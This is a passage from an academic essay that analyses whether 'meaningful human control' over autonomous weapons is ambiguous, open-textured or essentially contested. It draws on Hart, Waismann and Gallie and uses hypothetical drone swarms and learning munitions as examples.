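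Linguists have tests for telling the difference. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* describes one for cases where one understanding of a word is more specific than the other. If the word is ambiguous, a speaker can assert the general understanding and deny the specific one without contradicting herself. "Dog" can mean any animal of the species or, to a breeder, only a male, so "That dog isn't a dog" can be true of a female. "That lion isn't a lion" is a contradiction even when said of a lioness, because "lion" has one meaning that covers both sexes.

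X's and Z's understandings are related in the way the test requires, because Z's is the general one and X's the specific one. Anyone who must approve each action can also block it by withholding approval, so whatever satisfies X gives the operator a kind of veto, and people wrote the programs for all of these weapons. The test sentence is "The Harpy is under meaningful human control, but it isn't under meaningful human control". Most listeners would think the speaker had made a slip. If she added "because nobody approves its targets", they would probably hear her correcting herself. On this evidence the phrase behaves like "lion". The evidence is shaky, though, because Article 36 coined the phrase only in 2013, and it has no large community of speakers whose judgments could settle the matter.

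"The Harpy is under human control, but nobody controls it once it is in the air" sounds consistent because "once it is in the air" specifies a time. Similarly, somebody can truly say that it is raining and it isn't raining, meaning that it is raining in Geneva but not in New York. "Raining" has the same meaning both times, but the sentence leaves out the places, which the listener has to supply.

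A sentence about control can leave out more than that, because control relates a person, an object, a means and a time. Crootof's three states fill in these parts differently:

| | Who | Over what | By what means | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | an operator | each action of the weapon | approving it | before the action |
| State Y | an operator | each action of the weapon | overseeing it, with a veto | until it is too late to stop |
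| State Z | programmers | the weapon's behaviour in general | writing its program | before anyone deploys it |

Some of the disagreement disappears once the parts are filled in. Besides Nash, Crootof cites Mark Gubrud for X's understanding. Gubrud said that somebody may have programmed a weapon well, but "you are not controlling it when it makes those decisions". The American delegate in Carpenter's report thought that people control autonomous weapons through their programming. These statements are compatible, because Gubrud denies control at the moment of decision and the delegate claims it for an earlier time. They may well disagree about whether the law should demand the earlier or the later control, but neither has to be using "control" in a special sense.

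Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is a better candidate for a second meaning of "control". In the case of the sleeping commander, "She had control over the attack, and she didn't have control over it" can be true even if both halves refer to the same commander, the same attack and the same twenty minutes before the strike. The attack went as her reasons required, but she could do nothing to change it. Ordinarily a person exercises control by doing something, or at least by being able to. On the philosophers' account, control consists in a fit between the weapon's behaviour and human reasons, together with somebody who understands the weapon and answers for it.

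However, they offer this as a theory of what people wanted when they asked for meaningful human control, not as a new meaning of the phrase. Nozick's theory of knowledge also competes with older theories, and nobody concludes from this that "know" is ambiguous. If the comparison holds, X and the two philosophers have rival accounts of the same thing, and giving each account its own word would only hide that.

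### Control over what?

Speakers who dropped the last three words of Article 36's phrase left unspecified what humans should control. In 2014, under the heading "Meaningful Human Control over ______?", UNIDIR suggested three possibilities: the weapon system, the critical functions of the weapon, or the individual attack. It thought that each could be valid, but that it was "crucial" for speakers to name the one they meant.

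Whether a commander who fires a sensor-fused munition has control depends on what she is supposed to control. There is a good case that she controls the weapon, since she chose it, knew how it worked and decided when and where to fire it. She does not control the critical functions of selecting and striking a target, because the munition performs them itself. Whether she controls the individual attack depends on what counts as one attack. Firing at a column of vehicles could be a single attack that she controlled, or each strike could be a separate attack that she did not control.

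Article 36 recognized this difficulty in 2013. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects but held that control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need specific and timely consideration. It did not say how to count attacks.

"Critical functions" has a similar problem. According to UNIDIR, the Red Cross committee had described them as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Crootof, citing a later report by the committee, lists only selecting and attacking. Suppose a weapon acquires and tracks targets by itself, but an operator selects them and decides whether to fire. The weapon would comply with a rule requiring human control of the critical functions if the rule used the shorter list, but not if it used the longer one.

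Crootof also asks what a person controls within a single attack. It might be why something becomes a target, how force is used, who suffers harm, or when and where the harm falls. Decisions are also made at different levels. One commander sets the rules of engagement, another orders the attack and somebody else carries it out, and each controls something different. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which deals with AI in general, similarly argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that someone who loses it at a lower level may keep it at a higher one.

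UNIDIR's three objects, Crootof's three levels of command and the means that X, Y and Z prefer give 27 combinations. Some make little sense, since it is not the job of an officer who writes rules of engagement to veto single strikes. But a delegate who asks for meaningful human control without saying more could mean any of the others. On this stricter test, Ekelhof's bombing mission is a case of missing parts, although it looks like a case of ambiguity. The practical difference is small, because in both cases the speaker has to say more.

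There was still no agreement in 2025 on what humans should control. Zamani reports in his Lieber Institute essay that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants control over the critical functions, while some states want it at every stage, including design and development.

### Two roles in one paper

The two roles that Zamani found in Article 36's 2013 paper, a duty in every attack and a test for which weapons to ban, are compatible, but a weapon can fail the test even if its crew always do their duty. Article 36 asked the British government not to develop "systems that could undertake attacks without meaningful human control". If a ship's anti-missile gun has a manual mode and an automatic one, and its crew never switch on the automatic mode, they always do their duty. But the gun *could* attack without their control, so the wording of the ban covers it.

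A later statement by Article 36 avoids this problem. It calls for a prohibition on attacks without such control and on weapons that "do not allow" it. The gun does allow such control, so its crew may keep the gun. "Meaningful human control" can mean the same thing in both papers, and the difference is in the verb, which a careful drafter can fix.

Defining autonomous weapons by the absence of meaningful human control creates a further difficulty. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that "would select and engage targets without meaningful human control". The US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override. State Y considers a weapon with an override to be under meaningful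 human control, so if Y adopted the campaigners' definition, it would not class that weapon as autonomous. Two governments could then endorse a ban on autonomous weapons and later discover that one had meant to keep weapons the other had meant to abolish.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a basic definition should not prejudge the debates that follow it. By that standard, "meaningful human control" belongs in the rule about the weapon, not in its definition. The GGE seems to have taken this approach. Its agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, refers to engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This wording omits "meaningful human control" and counts only intervention by someone operating the system, which excludes a programmer who finished work years earlier.

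### Naming the sense and filling the blank

If the problem is missing parts, drafters can supply them. A rule might read, "Within the minute before a weapon fires at an object, a trained operator with a live picture of the target area must approve that object as a target." This wording specifies the person, the object, the means and the time. X, Y and Z would then agree that the Harpy breaks the rule, whatever they think of the rule.

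The rule would also settle Ekelhof's case if it covered guided bombs. The staff at headquarters approved the compound before take-off, which was too early, and the pilot could not see it through the cloud. So the rule would forbid a routine bombing mission by an ordinary manned aircraft. Most governments with an air force would object, and could propose a time limit of a day instead of a minute, and a staff officer instead of an operator. They could not have had this argument about the phrase "meaningful human control" alone, because nobody could tell what it would forbid.

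A clear rule also lets states use different senses of "control" for different weapons. They might require approval of each target for weapons that attack people, and accept a veto, or tight limits on area and time, for a ship's defence against missiles. States cannot reach such an agreement if each thinks the phrase already means the one kind of control it wants.

Crootof points out that defining a term more fully shifts the argument to new words, such as "informed", "sufficient" and "proper training". These words are vague, and drafters can remove some of the vagueness by stipulating a line. Other new words are ambiguous. A lawmaker who adopted the tracking condition, for example, would have to say which reasons the weapon must track. Suppose a commander orders a strike on what she takes to be a barracks, and the building is a hospital. Her belief is her reason for attacking, but the fact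 that the building is a hospital is an overwhelming reason not to. The weapon would track her reason if it struck and the reason against attacking if it held back.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports both readings. Their condition mentions the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, which suggests the hospital. But when a commander knowingly makes an unlawful attack, they say the weapon tracks her reasons, even though those reasons are the wrong ones.

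A more serious objection is that states may understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Suppose they replace "meaningful human control" with "approval control", "veto control" and "program control". X proposes a treaty that requires approval control, and Z refuses to sign. Each understands the other's position, but they disagree about which kind of control the law should require, and distinguishing the three kinds does not settle that.

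The history of the talks gives the objection some support. UNIDIR set out the main objects of control in 2014, within months of the first CCW meeting on the subject, and Crootof described the three states two years later. If the parties had merely misunderstood each other, a few meetings should have cleared that up. This evidence isn't conclusive, since states may have had reasons for not asking each other what they meant, and some people defend the phrase's openness as useful to negotiators. But it makes it unlikely that ambiguity is the whole problem.

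How much it helps to separate the meanings then depends on the states' reasons, as it did for the two that wanted thirty seconds of review for different purposes. Z's test results could persuade X only if X wants approval in order to catch mistakes. Z may also not want to give up the word "meaningful". A government that accepted the label "program control" for its own weapons, while X's were labelled "meaningful human control", would publicly concede that its weapons lacked what nearly everyone says they must have.

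## Open texture: weapons the words did not foresee

Suppose the CCW parties clear up the ambiguity by adopting Article 36's full wording, meaningful human control over individual attacks, and agreeing on who must have the control and when. A few years later an engineer builds a weapon that none of them imagined, and nobody can tell whether the rule allows it. A defender of the phrase can reply that this happens to every rule, because laws use general words and no drafter can list every future invention. On this view, the phrase is no worse than "vehicle" or "reasonable care", and its critics are asking for something that no law provides.

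### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945 by imagining that he goes next door to check for a cat. He sees it, strokes it and makes it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It could be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. People have used the word "cat" for centuries without trouble, but their use of it doesn't settle which description is right.

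Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define open texture more exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the facts about *a* determine whether *P* is true of *a*. They add that such words often rest on an unstated assumption, such as that cats stay roughly cat-sized. The open texture becomes apparent when the assumption fails, as it did for "mother" when it became possible for one woman to carry a child from another's egg.

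A vague word already has borderline cases, such as the operator with 40 seconds to review a target, who is hard to classify. With an open-textured word such as "cat", people may agree about every cat that has ever lived and still disagree about one born next year. Waismann wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot". A legislator who finds "tall" too vague can write 1.835 metres, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use, because she knows that height is the source of the trouble. She can't write a similar rule for "cat" because she doesn't know which assumption will fail.

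Philosophers dispute how distinct vagueness and open texture are. Ben-Yami argues that Waismann is wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether one is a kind of the other. The difference still matters to lawmakers, who can reduce vagueness before a hard case arrives but can deal with open texture only afterwards.

Waismann also asked what we would say of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Many philosophers now think that words like "gold" do not have this problem, because scientists can find out what gold is. Scientists cannot settle what "attack" and "control" mean in the same way, since no laboratory test could show how many attacks a group of drones has carried out.

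The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. His example is a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share only some features with cars, and no convention settles whether they count as vehicles. Rules therefore have a settled core and a disputed margin. Hart uses "open texture" more loosely than Waismann did, since bicycles were foreseeable. His example of a toy car is closer to Waismann's cat because it is a case the rule's makers did not foresee.

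Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot avoid such cases. They don't know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, and so they have not settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet is worth the exclusion of cars. It has not decided whether quiet is worth more than the pleasure of a child who arrives with an electric toy car, and the park keeper cannot find out what the council wanted by looking more closely at the toy. Somebody has to choose between the two interests, and that choice makes both the council's aim and the meaning of "vehicle" in this rule more definite.

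A drafter could try to prevent this by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The keeper would have an answer, but the drafter would have banned the toy and motorised wheelchairs without considering either. Hart says that such a drafter settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Where circumstances vary too much for a simple rule, he thinks the law does better with a standard such as "due care", which people apply themselves, subject to correction by a court. Weapons vary at least as much as drivers do, so this is a reasonable argument for leaving "meaningful" as it is.

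### A swarm that shares out its targets

A commander sends one drone to destroy one radar. She makes one decision and one strike follows, so it doesn't matter whether "an individual attack" means the decision or the strike.

Next, the commander sends twenty drones against twenty missile launchers in a field, having assigned each drone a launcher before take-off. One person might call this a single attack and another might call it twenty. She has considered every launcher, so she has control either way.

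If the drones divide the launchers among themselves after take-off, the commander no longer knows which drone will hit which launcher. But she still chose every target, and it is hard to see why it should matter which drone hits which.

In the last version, the drones search fifty square kilometres for anything that fits a target profile, a general description of the kind of object to strike. About thirty objects may fit it, and some of them will drive into the area after the launch. The drones share what they find and strike the twenty most valuable. A drone heading for a launcher may turn towards a command vehicle that another has spotted.

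If the swarm's whole operation is one attack, the commander can claim control over it, because she chose the area, the time and the kinds of target. If each strike is an attack, she controlled none of them individually, because she never considered any particular object. The formula "control over individual attacks" does not settle which way to count. Until now, a person's decision to attack and the choice of an object to strike had gone together closely enough that nobody needed to say which of them "attack" meant. The swarm separates them, much as implanting one woman's egg in another separated the genetic and gestational senses of "mother". More facts about the drones would not settle the question. Someone has to decide whether a commander must consider each object, or only the limits within which the drones choose.

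Swarms are only partly a surprise, though. The question of how to count attacks already arose with the sensor-fused munition, and Article 36 left it open in 2013. The formula had this gap from the beginning, and swarms make it harder to ignore.

A stricter rule may have the same gap. According to *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua 2020), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed to the CCW in 2016 that no weapon should move by itself from one attack to the next without a human legal judgement on each. The commander of the swarm could answer that the swarm never moves to a second attack.

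The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does better in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which counts strikes instead of attacks. It requires users to make sure before activation that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The commander would then have to judge about thirty objects, and whatever else might arrive. Her task grows if the harm depends on which objects the drones strike together, for instance because two of the vehicles are on the only two bridges to a hospital. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose twenty objects out of thirty. The ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits that keep the number of outcomes small. Counting strikes fixes the formula for swarms, but a drafter would be unlikely to think of replacing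 "attacks" with "strikes" before seeing a weapon for which the difference matters.

### A weapon that changes its target model

The second weapon is a hard case for the word "control". A munition circles over an area for three days, looking for missile launchers. It recognises them using a statistical model that its software has learned from pictures. The commander has studied the test results and is satisfied with them. On the second day the enemy covers its launchers with tarpaulins. The munition records missiles rising from covered vehicles and adjusts its model. On the third day it destroys a long vehicle under a tarpaulin, which is a launcher.

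The commander wanted launchers destroyed, and the new model finds them better than the one she approved. But she couldn't have predicted at launch that the munition would strike covered vehicles, and nobody has assessed what else people in the area keep under tarpaulins. With a fixed model, if she knew the weapon well at launch, she also knew what sort of thing it would strike on the third day. Because a good weapon did both what the commander wanted and what she expected, nobody had to decide which of the two control requires.

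If technicians updated the model between flights and the commander studied new tests each time, the formula would still work. It fails when the model changes between her last decision and the strike. Even then, a small correction for fading light would hardly deprive her of control, so the case also involves ordinary vagueness about how much change is too much.

Hua describes a more drastic possibility, a weapon that uses reinforcement learning. Such a weapon improves by trial and error and can do so while in use, so even its developers may be unable to predict how it will behave. Open texture doesn't explain the dispute about these weapons, because the ICRC and Hua classify them in much the same way and disagree about whether the law should insist on human control. The ICRC holds that a user who cannot understand or predict a weapon lacks control over its effects, and it wants a treaty to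 ban such weapons. Hua agrees that anyone would find it difficult to control a learning weapon meaningfully, but replies that human control may be "unnecessary or even detrimental" to compliance with the law, because the weapon might one day spare more civilians than its operators would.

### Unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons

UNIDIR suggested in 2014 that states might not need to define meaningful human control precisely. Treaties on the law of war also leave "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined, and UNIDIR counted both among the concepts states widely share.

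*Customary Principles*, a chapter on weapons law, explains that all weapons cause suffering and that the rule against unnecessary suffering forbids those that make it worse without any corresponding military use. Lawyers broadly agree that the rule exists but not on how to show that a weapon breaks it, according to the commentary *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, says the rule's meaning is still unclear, even though the ICRC has tried to set out objective criteria. States nevertheless restated the rule in a 1977 treaty.

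The other test forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". Crootof explains that these are weapons nobody could use in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. According to the ICRC, state practice points to weapons whose effects people cannot control in time and space. A US Air Force manual gives the example of biological weapons, because their effects escape the launcher's control. So weapons law already relies on a notion of control, and biological weapons are a clear case of its absence.

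The dispute between campaigners and the United States over "smart" mines shows how a new weapon can expose a gap in this test. The old anti-personnel mines struck soldiers and civilians alike and stayed dangerous for years, so people could call them indiscriminate by nature without saying which fault made them so. Smart mines also struck soldiers and civilians alike, but did not stay dangerous for nearly as long. Both sides knew how the mines worked, but nobody applying the test had needed to separate the two faults before.

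No court decided the question. States adopted numerical limits in 1996 and then a ban in 1997, which binds only the states that join it. The United States had still not signed in 2012, according to a newspaper article that Crootof cites. Defenders of "meaningful human control" are therefore right that accepted tests fail in the same way.

But the older rule against unnecessary suffering had the advantage of starting from an agreed example of a forbidden weapon. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Greenwood's *The Law of Weaponry* calls the first treaty of its kind, banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grammes and explained why in its preamble. The general prohibition entered a treaty 31 years later, in 1899. With meaningful human control, the formula came first, and governments have yet to agree on a weapon that it forbids.

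### New cases without a court

In Hart's account, a court or an official settles the doubtful case, and other people can then rely on the decision. In weapons law, the substitutes are states' reviews of their own weapons, state practice and review conferences.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The word "some" lets reviewers draw distinctions as a judge would, for example by approving the swarm over open sea and rejecting it over farmland. But another state's lawyers need not follow the decision and may never hear of it. The weapon that changes its model raises a further problem, because by the time it strikes it may have replaced the model the reviewers examined. The reviewers would have to approve the way it learns instead, which is harder to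 test.

Crootof hopes that states will give the phrase content by applying it. Governments see some of what others use, and they can object. However, Hua notes that there is little case law or state practice on new military technologies. For cyber warfare, groups of experts tried to fill the gap with the *Tallinn Manual*, but Hua finds its guidance on the duty to take constant care of civilians too vague to show whether that duty requires any human control. Practice can also settle a question without anyone deliberately deciding it. The ICRC warns that states are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what. If several armies use swarms and nobody objects, swarms will come to seem compatible with human control.

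A review conference can weigh the question openly and set numerical limits, which judges seldom do. The CCW parties did this for mines in 1996, sixteen years after the original protocol. A review conference is closer to another of Hart's examples, the regulator who decides what counts as a "fair rate" for an industry. But Hart's regulator can bind a firm that disagrees, while the CCW cannot adopt a text if one government refuses.

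International judges sometimes give opinions on weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, in a passage that Hua quotes, called nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules on suffering and indiscriminate harm. But this was an advisory opinion, which does not bind states, and governments could hardly request an opinion on each new drone.

Hart also describes competitive games that people play without an official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves, and although each wants to win, they usually agree on the score. A treaty without a court could work this way, with governments judging their own weapons and each other's. The players manage because they agree about nearly every point.

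### Whether the phrase has a core

Hart's margin of uncertainty surrounds a core of settled cases, so a park keeper who is unsure whether a toy car counts as a vehicle can compare it with a real car. The same method would work for a swarm of weapons if governments agreed on some cases of meaningful human control.

There is evidence that they do. Crootof's well-informed operator and her woman with the red light are meant to be cases that nobody disputes. Crootof also cites a 2016 Article 36 briefing that starts from the premises that people broadly reject a machine that applies force without any human control, and that somebody who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* looks for common ground among the published accounts and combines their elements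 into one framework. This shows agreement among people who write such accounts, but it is weaker evidence of agreement among governments.

Of Crootof's three states, X wants a person to approve each action, Y wants a person with a veto, and Z thinks that programming is enough. All three accept that the informed operator who approves everything has meaningful human control. But a prohibition also needs agreed examples of what it forbids. Everybody agrees that Hart's rule keeps cars out of the park, and the rule would be useless if they agreed only that it lets pedestrians in. Z sees no breach in the case of the woman with the red light, because people programmed her weapon, and it would say the same of any other weapon that people programmed. If a real government holds Z's view, "meaningful human control" has an agreed core of permitted weapons but no agreed core of forbidden ones.

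The evidence for such a government is a second-hand report of one delegate's remark, so Z may not exist. If it doesn't, the woman with the red light could serve as the shared example, and the phrase would have a small core.

But the swarm shows that a small core might not help much. X would forbid the last version, in which the drones choose their own targets, because nobody approved the individual strikes. Z would allow it because people programmed the drones. Neither state has to decide how to count attacks, and neither finds the case hard. Open texture is a problem only for a government that accepts Article 36's formula and has not yet asked what "individual attacks" means. X and Z disagreed before anyone built a swarm, and they would disagree about the much older Harpy for the same reasons.

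Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that a rule's language alone never settles a case, even a core one. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which local patriots want to mount a lorry from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. A lorry is clearly a vehicle, but to decide whether the rule excludes this one, the keeper has to know what the rule is for. The council wanted quiet and the memorial makes no noise, so he can decide. Likewise, an official who has to rule on a swarm needs to know why governments want human control over attacks.

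## Essential contestedness: disagreement about what human control is for

The park keeper could admit the memorial lorry because the council had banned vehicles for one reason, to keep the park quiet. People want human control over attacks for several reasons. Some think that people catch mistakes that machines miss. Some want a person who will answer for a wrongful killing. Others hold that a human being should decide whether another dies, however accurate the machine is. An official who has to rule on a swarm may find that these purposes support different decisions. If so, the parties may understand each other, and a definition will not resolve their disagreement because each would want a different one.

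### Three purposes and two weapons

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) surveys all three purposes. Writers who stress compliance see control as a safeguard against malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour, which could lead to breaches of the laws of war. Writers who stress responsibility argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a weapon did unless some person was involved. Writers who stress respect for the people targeted appeal to human dignity, but explain it in different ways. Some say a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. Peter Asaro holds that justice depends on human reason, so it cannot be handed over to an automated process.

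In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a British parliamentary committee, the political scientist Enemark distinguishes more broadly between people who judge weapons by their outcomes and those who ask whether a moral agent made the decision.

Suppose an army wants a sentry drone that will watch a mountain pass and fire at enemy soldiers who try to cross. In trials, 4 of every 1,000 strikes hit a civilian when the drone chose the targets, compared with 10 when trained operators chose them on a screen. The commander who activates the drone has studied the trials and accepts that she must answer for what it does.

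Someone who wants human control to ensure compliance should prefer the drone, because operators would kill six more civilians per thousand strikes than it would. Someone who wants control to ensure respect for the people targeted should reject the drone, because nobody considered the man in the pass before it killed him. Halving the drone's errors would not affect this objection.

Whether the commander had enough control to be responsible depends on what kind of responsibility one wants. The commander understood the drone and agreed to answer for it, which may be enough. But Crootof points out that an operator can make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and the weapon can still cause a serious violation that nobody intended. On her reading, international criminal law punishes only wilful conduct, so nobody would be guilty. She would rather make states liable for "war torts",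 which would compensate the victims. The commander's control is therefore not enough for someone who wants a person sent to prison, though victims could perhaps be compensated without involving the commander at all.

The Harpy, which searches for radars, attracts different objections. Enemark complains that it apparently cannot call off its attack when people unexpectedly come near the radar. This complaint is about compliance, because the weapon fails to spare civilians. The argument that a person should decide on each killing has less force, because the Harpy selects equipment, although the radar's crew may die too. A sensor that reliably turned the Harpy away from bystanders would meet most of the objection to it, but no sensor would do the same for the sentry drone. So, depending on which of the three purposes they apply, people can reach opposite verdicts on one weapon and rank two weapons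 in opposite orders.

### Mercy against extra lives

Shany and Shereshevsky accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still want human control because those laws permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them, so a soldier can always hold his fire.

They take an example from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man was plainly a fellow creature. The law would have allowed the shot, and a weapon programmed to fire at every legitimate target would have taken it. An army of such weapons would always use all the force the law permits.

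An obvious objection to arguments from compassion is that soldiers also feel anger and fear, and some commit atrocities. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore base their case on the soldier's ability to choose. A soldier may hold his fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, so his target can still hope to be spared until he shoots.

But a weapon could leave its targets hope without anyone choosing to spare them, as a drone would if it spared one legitimate target in twenty at random. If this drone seems little better than one that always fires, then the value lies in a person's choice and not in the outcome being uncertain. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument from the structure of the law. They are less sure how it would affect the argument from choice, since a program would have fixed its acts of mercy in advance.

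Their view could cross a limit that Crootof sets. She thinks meaningful human control can usefully add to the existing targeting rules, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. She calls these rules an interpretive floor, and she would reject outright any definition that puts control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

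Crootof mainly criticizes a definition that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control offered in 2014, which requires full awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack and a quick means of stopping it. She imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. A pilot can turn back, which is often impossible for a munition. But the munition keeps the attacker's troops out of danger, and because it is accurate it needs less explosive force, which makes harm to civilians less likely. A rule that pushed the commander towards the bomber would increase human control but lead to more deaths.

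Shany and Shereshevsky do not insist that a person pick each target, which narrows the conflict. Their working definition requires only that an operator can intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. An operator who can only cancel the drone's strikes will never kill a civilian whom the drone would have spared. Her role leads to more deaths only if waiting for her or using the radio link is dangerous. Suppose the link lets the enemy find her post, and six more soldiers die there for every thousand strikes. Crootof would have to reject the link. Shany and Shereshevsky would have to weigh the six deaths against the loss of choice. They accept that saving lives can matter more, particularly if autonomous weapons "dramatically" outperform people, but they do not say how much better the weapons would have to be.

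Part of this dispute is factual. Orwell in effect cancelled a lawful strike. If operators did the same in 20 of every thousand strikes, 20 enemy soldiers would live, and the operators would have saved more people than had died because of the link. It isn't clear whether Crootof would count those 20, though she does argue that precise weapons benefit both sides. But if the records showed that operators never cancel a lawful strike, Crootof's view would give no reason to have the link. Shany and Shereshevsky could still say that each operator had been free to cancel and that this freedom is worth something, so the records would not settle the disagreement.

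### Gallie's bowlers

Disputes about art, democracy and social justice last for generations. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some of these disputes are "perfectly genuine" rather than the result of confusion or self-interest. Each side has respectable arguments and evidence, but no argument can resolve the dispute.

He imagines a championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. There are no points, judges or seasons, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to win the others over. All the teams need some of each skill, but they rank the skills differently.

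From this example Gallie draws seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. Meaningful human control clearly meets four of them.

| Gallie's condition | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|
| The term praises an achievement | Yes. Hardly any government would say that its weapons lack it |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: information, time to think, the power to stop, a person who answers |
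| People can rank the parts differently without contradiction | Yes. Each purpose puts a different part first |
| Circumstances can change the achievement in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as with swarms and weapons that learn |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and defends its use against theirs | Scholars do. Governments do so less clearly |
| The rival uses come from an exemplar whose authority all sides accept | Doubtful |
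| Competition between the uses plausibly develops the achievement as well as possible | Doubtful |

The condition about ranking resembles combinatory vagueness, which made it hard to compare the coastal battery with the loitering drone because the weights were missing. Here, however, each party has its own weights and a reason for them. Gallie also notes that an essentially contested concept is liable to be ambiguous at first and stays vague. Evidence that "meaningful human control" is vague or ambiguous therefore doesn't count against calling it essentially contested.

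Scholars defend their own readings of the phrase against rival ones. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that control could include design and the decision to deploy, and they explain why they prefer a narrower reading. Crootof names a rival definition and attacks it. In 2015, by contrast, the American delegation called the phrase too narrow and asked to speak of human judgment instead. In Gallie's terms, it proposed a different game rather than claiming to be champion at the existing one.

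### Aimed fire and command as exemplars

Gallie's exemplar is an original team, or a tradition of teams, whose play everybody accepts as the way to play. He needs it to answer a critic who says that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers are playing different games and only think they are rivals. The same critic could say that compliance, responsibility and respect are separate goals, and that people argue only because they have given them one name. If meaningful human control has nothing like an exemplar, the critic may be right, and the disagreement would come from an unusually stubborn ambiguity.

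The phrase dates only from 2013, but that does not rule out essential contestedness. Gallie counts art as essentially contested even though he remarks that it is a fairly recent theoretical concept. He admits that art has no single exemplar, because it has had several independent traditions, but he thinks it is fairly easy to see in an intelligent discussion which of them people have in mind. A recent phrase might likewise refer to an older practice.

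Aimed fire is one candidate. A rifleman sees a man, recognises him as an enemy, decides to shoot and pulls the trigger. He has information, time to think and the power to hold back, and everybody knows who fired. People who disagree about what control is for can each find what they value in this case, much as each team finds its favourite skill in the original team's bowling. But armies have never treated aimed fire as the standard for all weapons. Crootof quotes analysts at the Center for a New American Security, who say that people have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. A rifle shot may therefore be the clearest case of control without setting the standard for how gunners ought to fire.

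Command has more authority as an exemplar. Armies have long accepted that an officer controls soldiers she cannot see, gives them orders in general terms and answers for the result. A government that wants autonomous weapons could treat the drone as another subordinate. But a subordinate can refuse an order or decline to shoot, and according to Shany and Shereshevsky the drone lacks this ability. The choice of exemplar therefore becomes part of the dispute, since command suits one side and aimed fire suits the other.

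Gallie himself applies the condition loosely. His exemplar for democracy is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, perhaps several traditions, and he says that its vagueness doesn't weaken its influence. By that standard, the long effort to restrain killing in war might serve as the exemplar for meaningful human control, and most parties would claim to continue it. But almost any term of praise has a similar tradition behind it, and if the condition is that easy to meet, meeting it doesn't answer the critic.

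The benefits of competition are also doubtful. Scholars have improved their accounts by attacking each other's, as Gallie would predict. But the players in his game compete only for a title, whereas the CCW parties' armies acquire weapons while the parties argue about control. Gallie also warns that his defence of such contests would fail if they impoverished the players or divided them savagely, and he even doubts whether rivalry over the word "democracy" does more good than harm.

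### One concept, several conceptions

John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin offer a way to describe such disputes without an exemplar. In 1971 Rawls distinguished the concept of justice, which people share, from their conceptions of it, which differ. Roughly, everyone can agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between their claims, but people disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Dworkin used the distinction between concept and conception to interpret legal texts. If a father's will divides his house "fairly" between a son and the daughter who nursed him, the daughter can argue that he told his executors to do what is fair, not what he thought fair, even if he privately thought that fair meant equal. The will contains the concept of fairness, and the executors need a conception of it to apply the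 will.

The shared concept of meaningful human control might be that people must keep whatever control over the use of force makes that use acceptable. Compliance, responsibility and respect then lead to rival conceptions, because each gives a different account of what makes the use of force acceptable. This shared concept is thin, but no thinner than Rawls's formula, and it lets a lawyer say that two governments with different conceptions disagree about the same thing.

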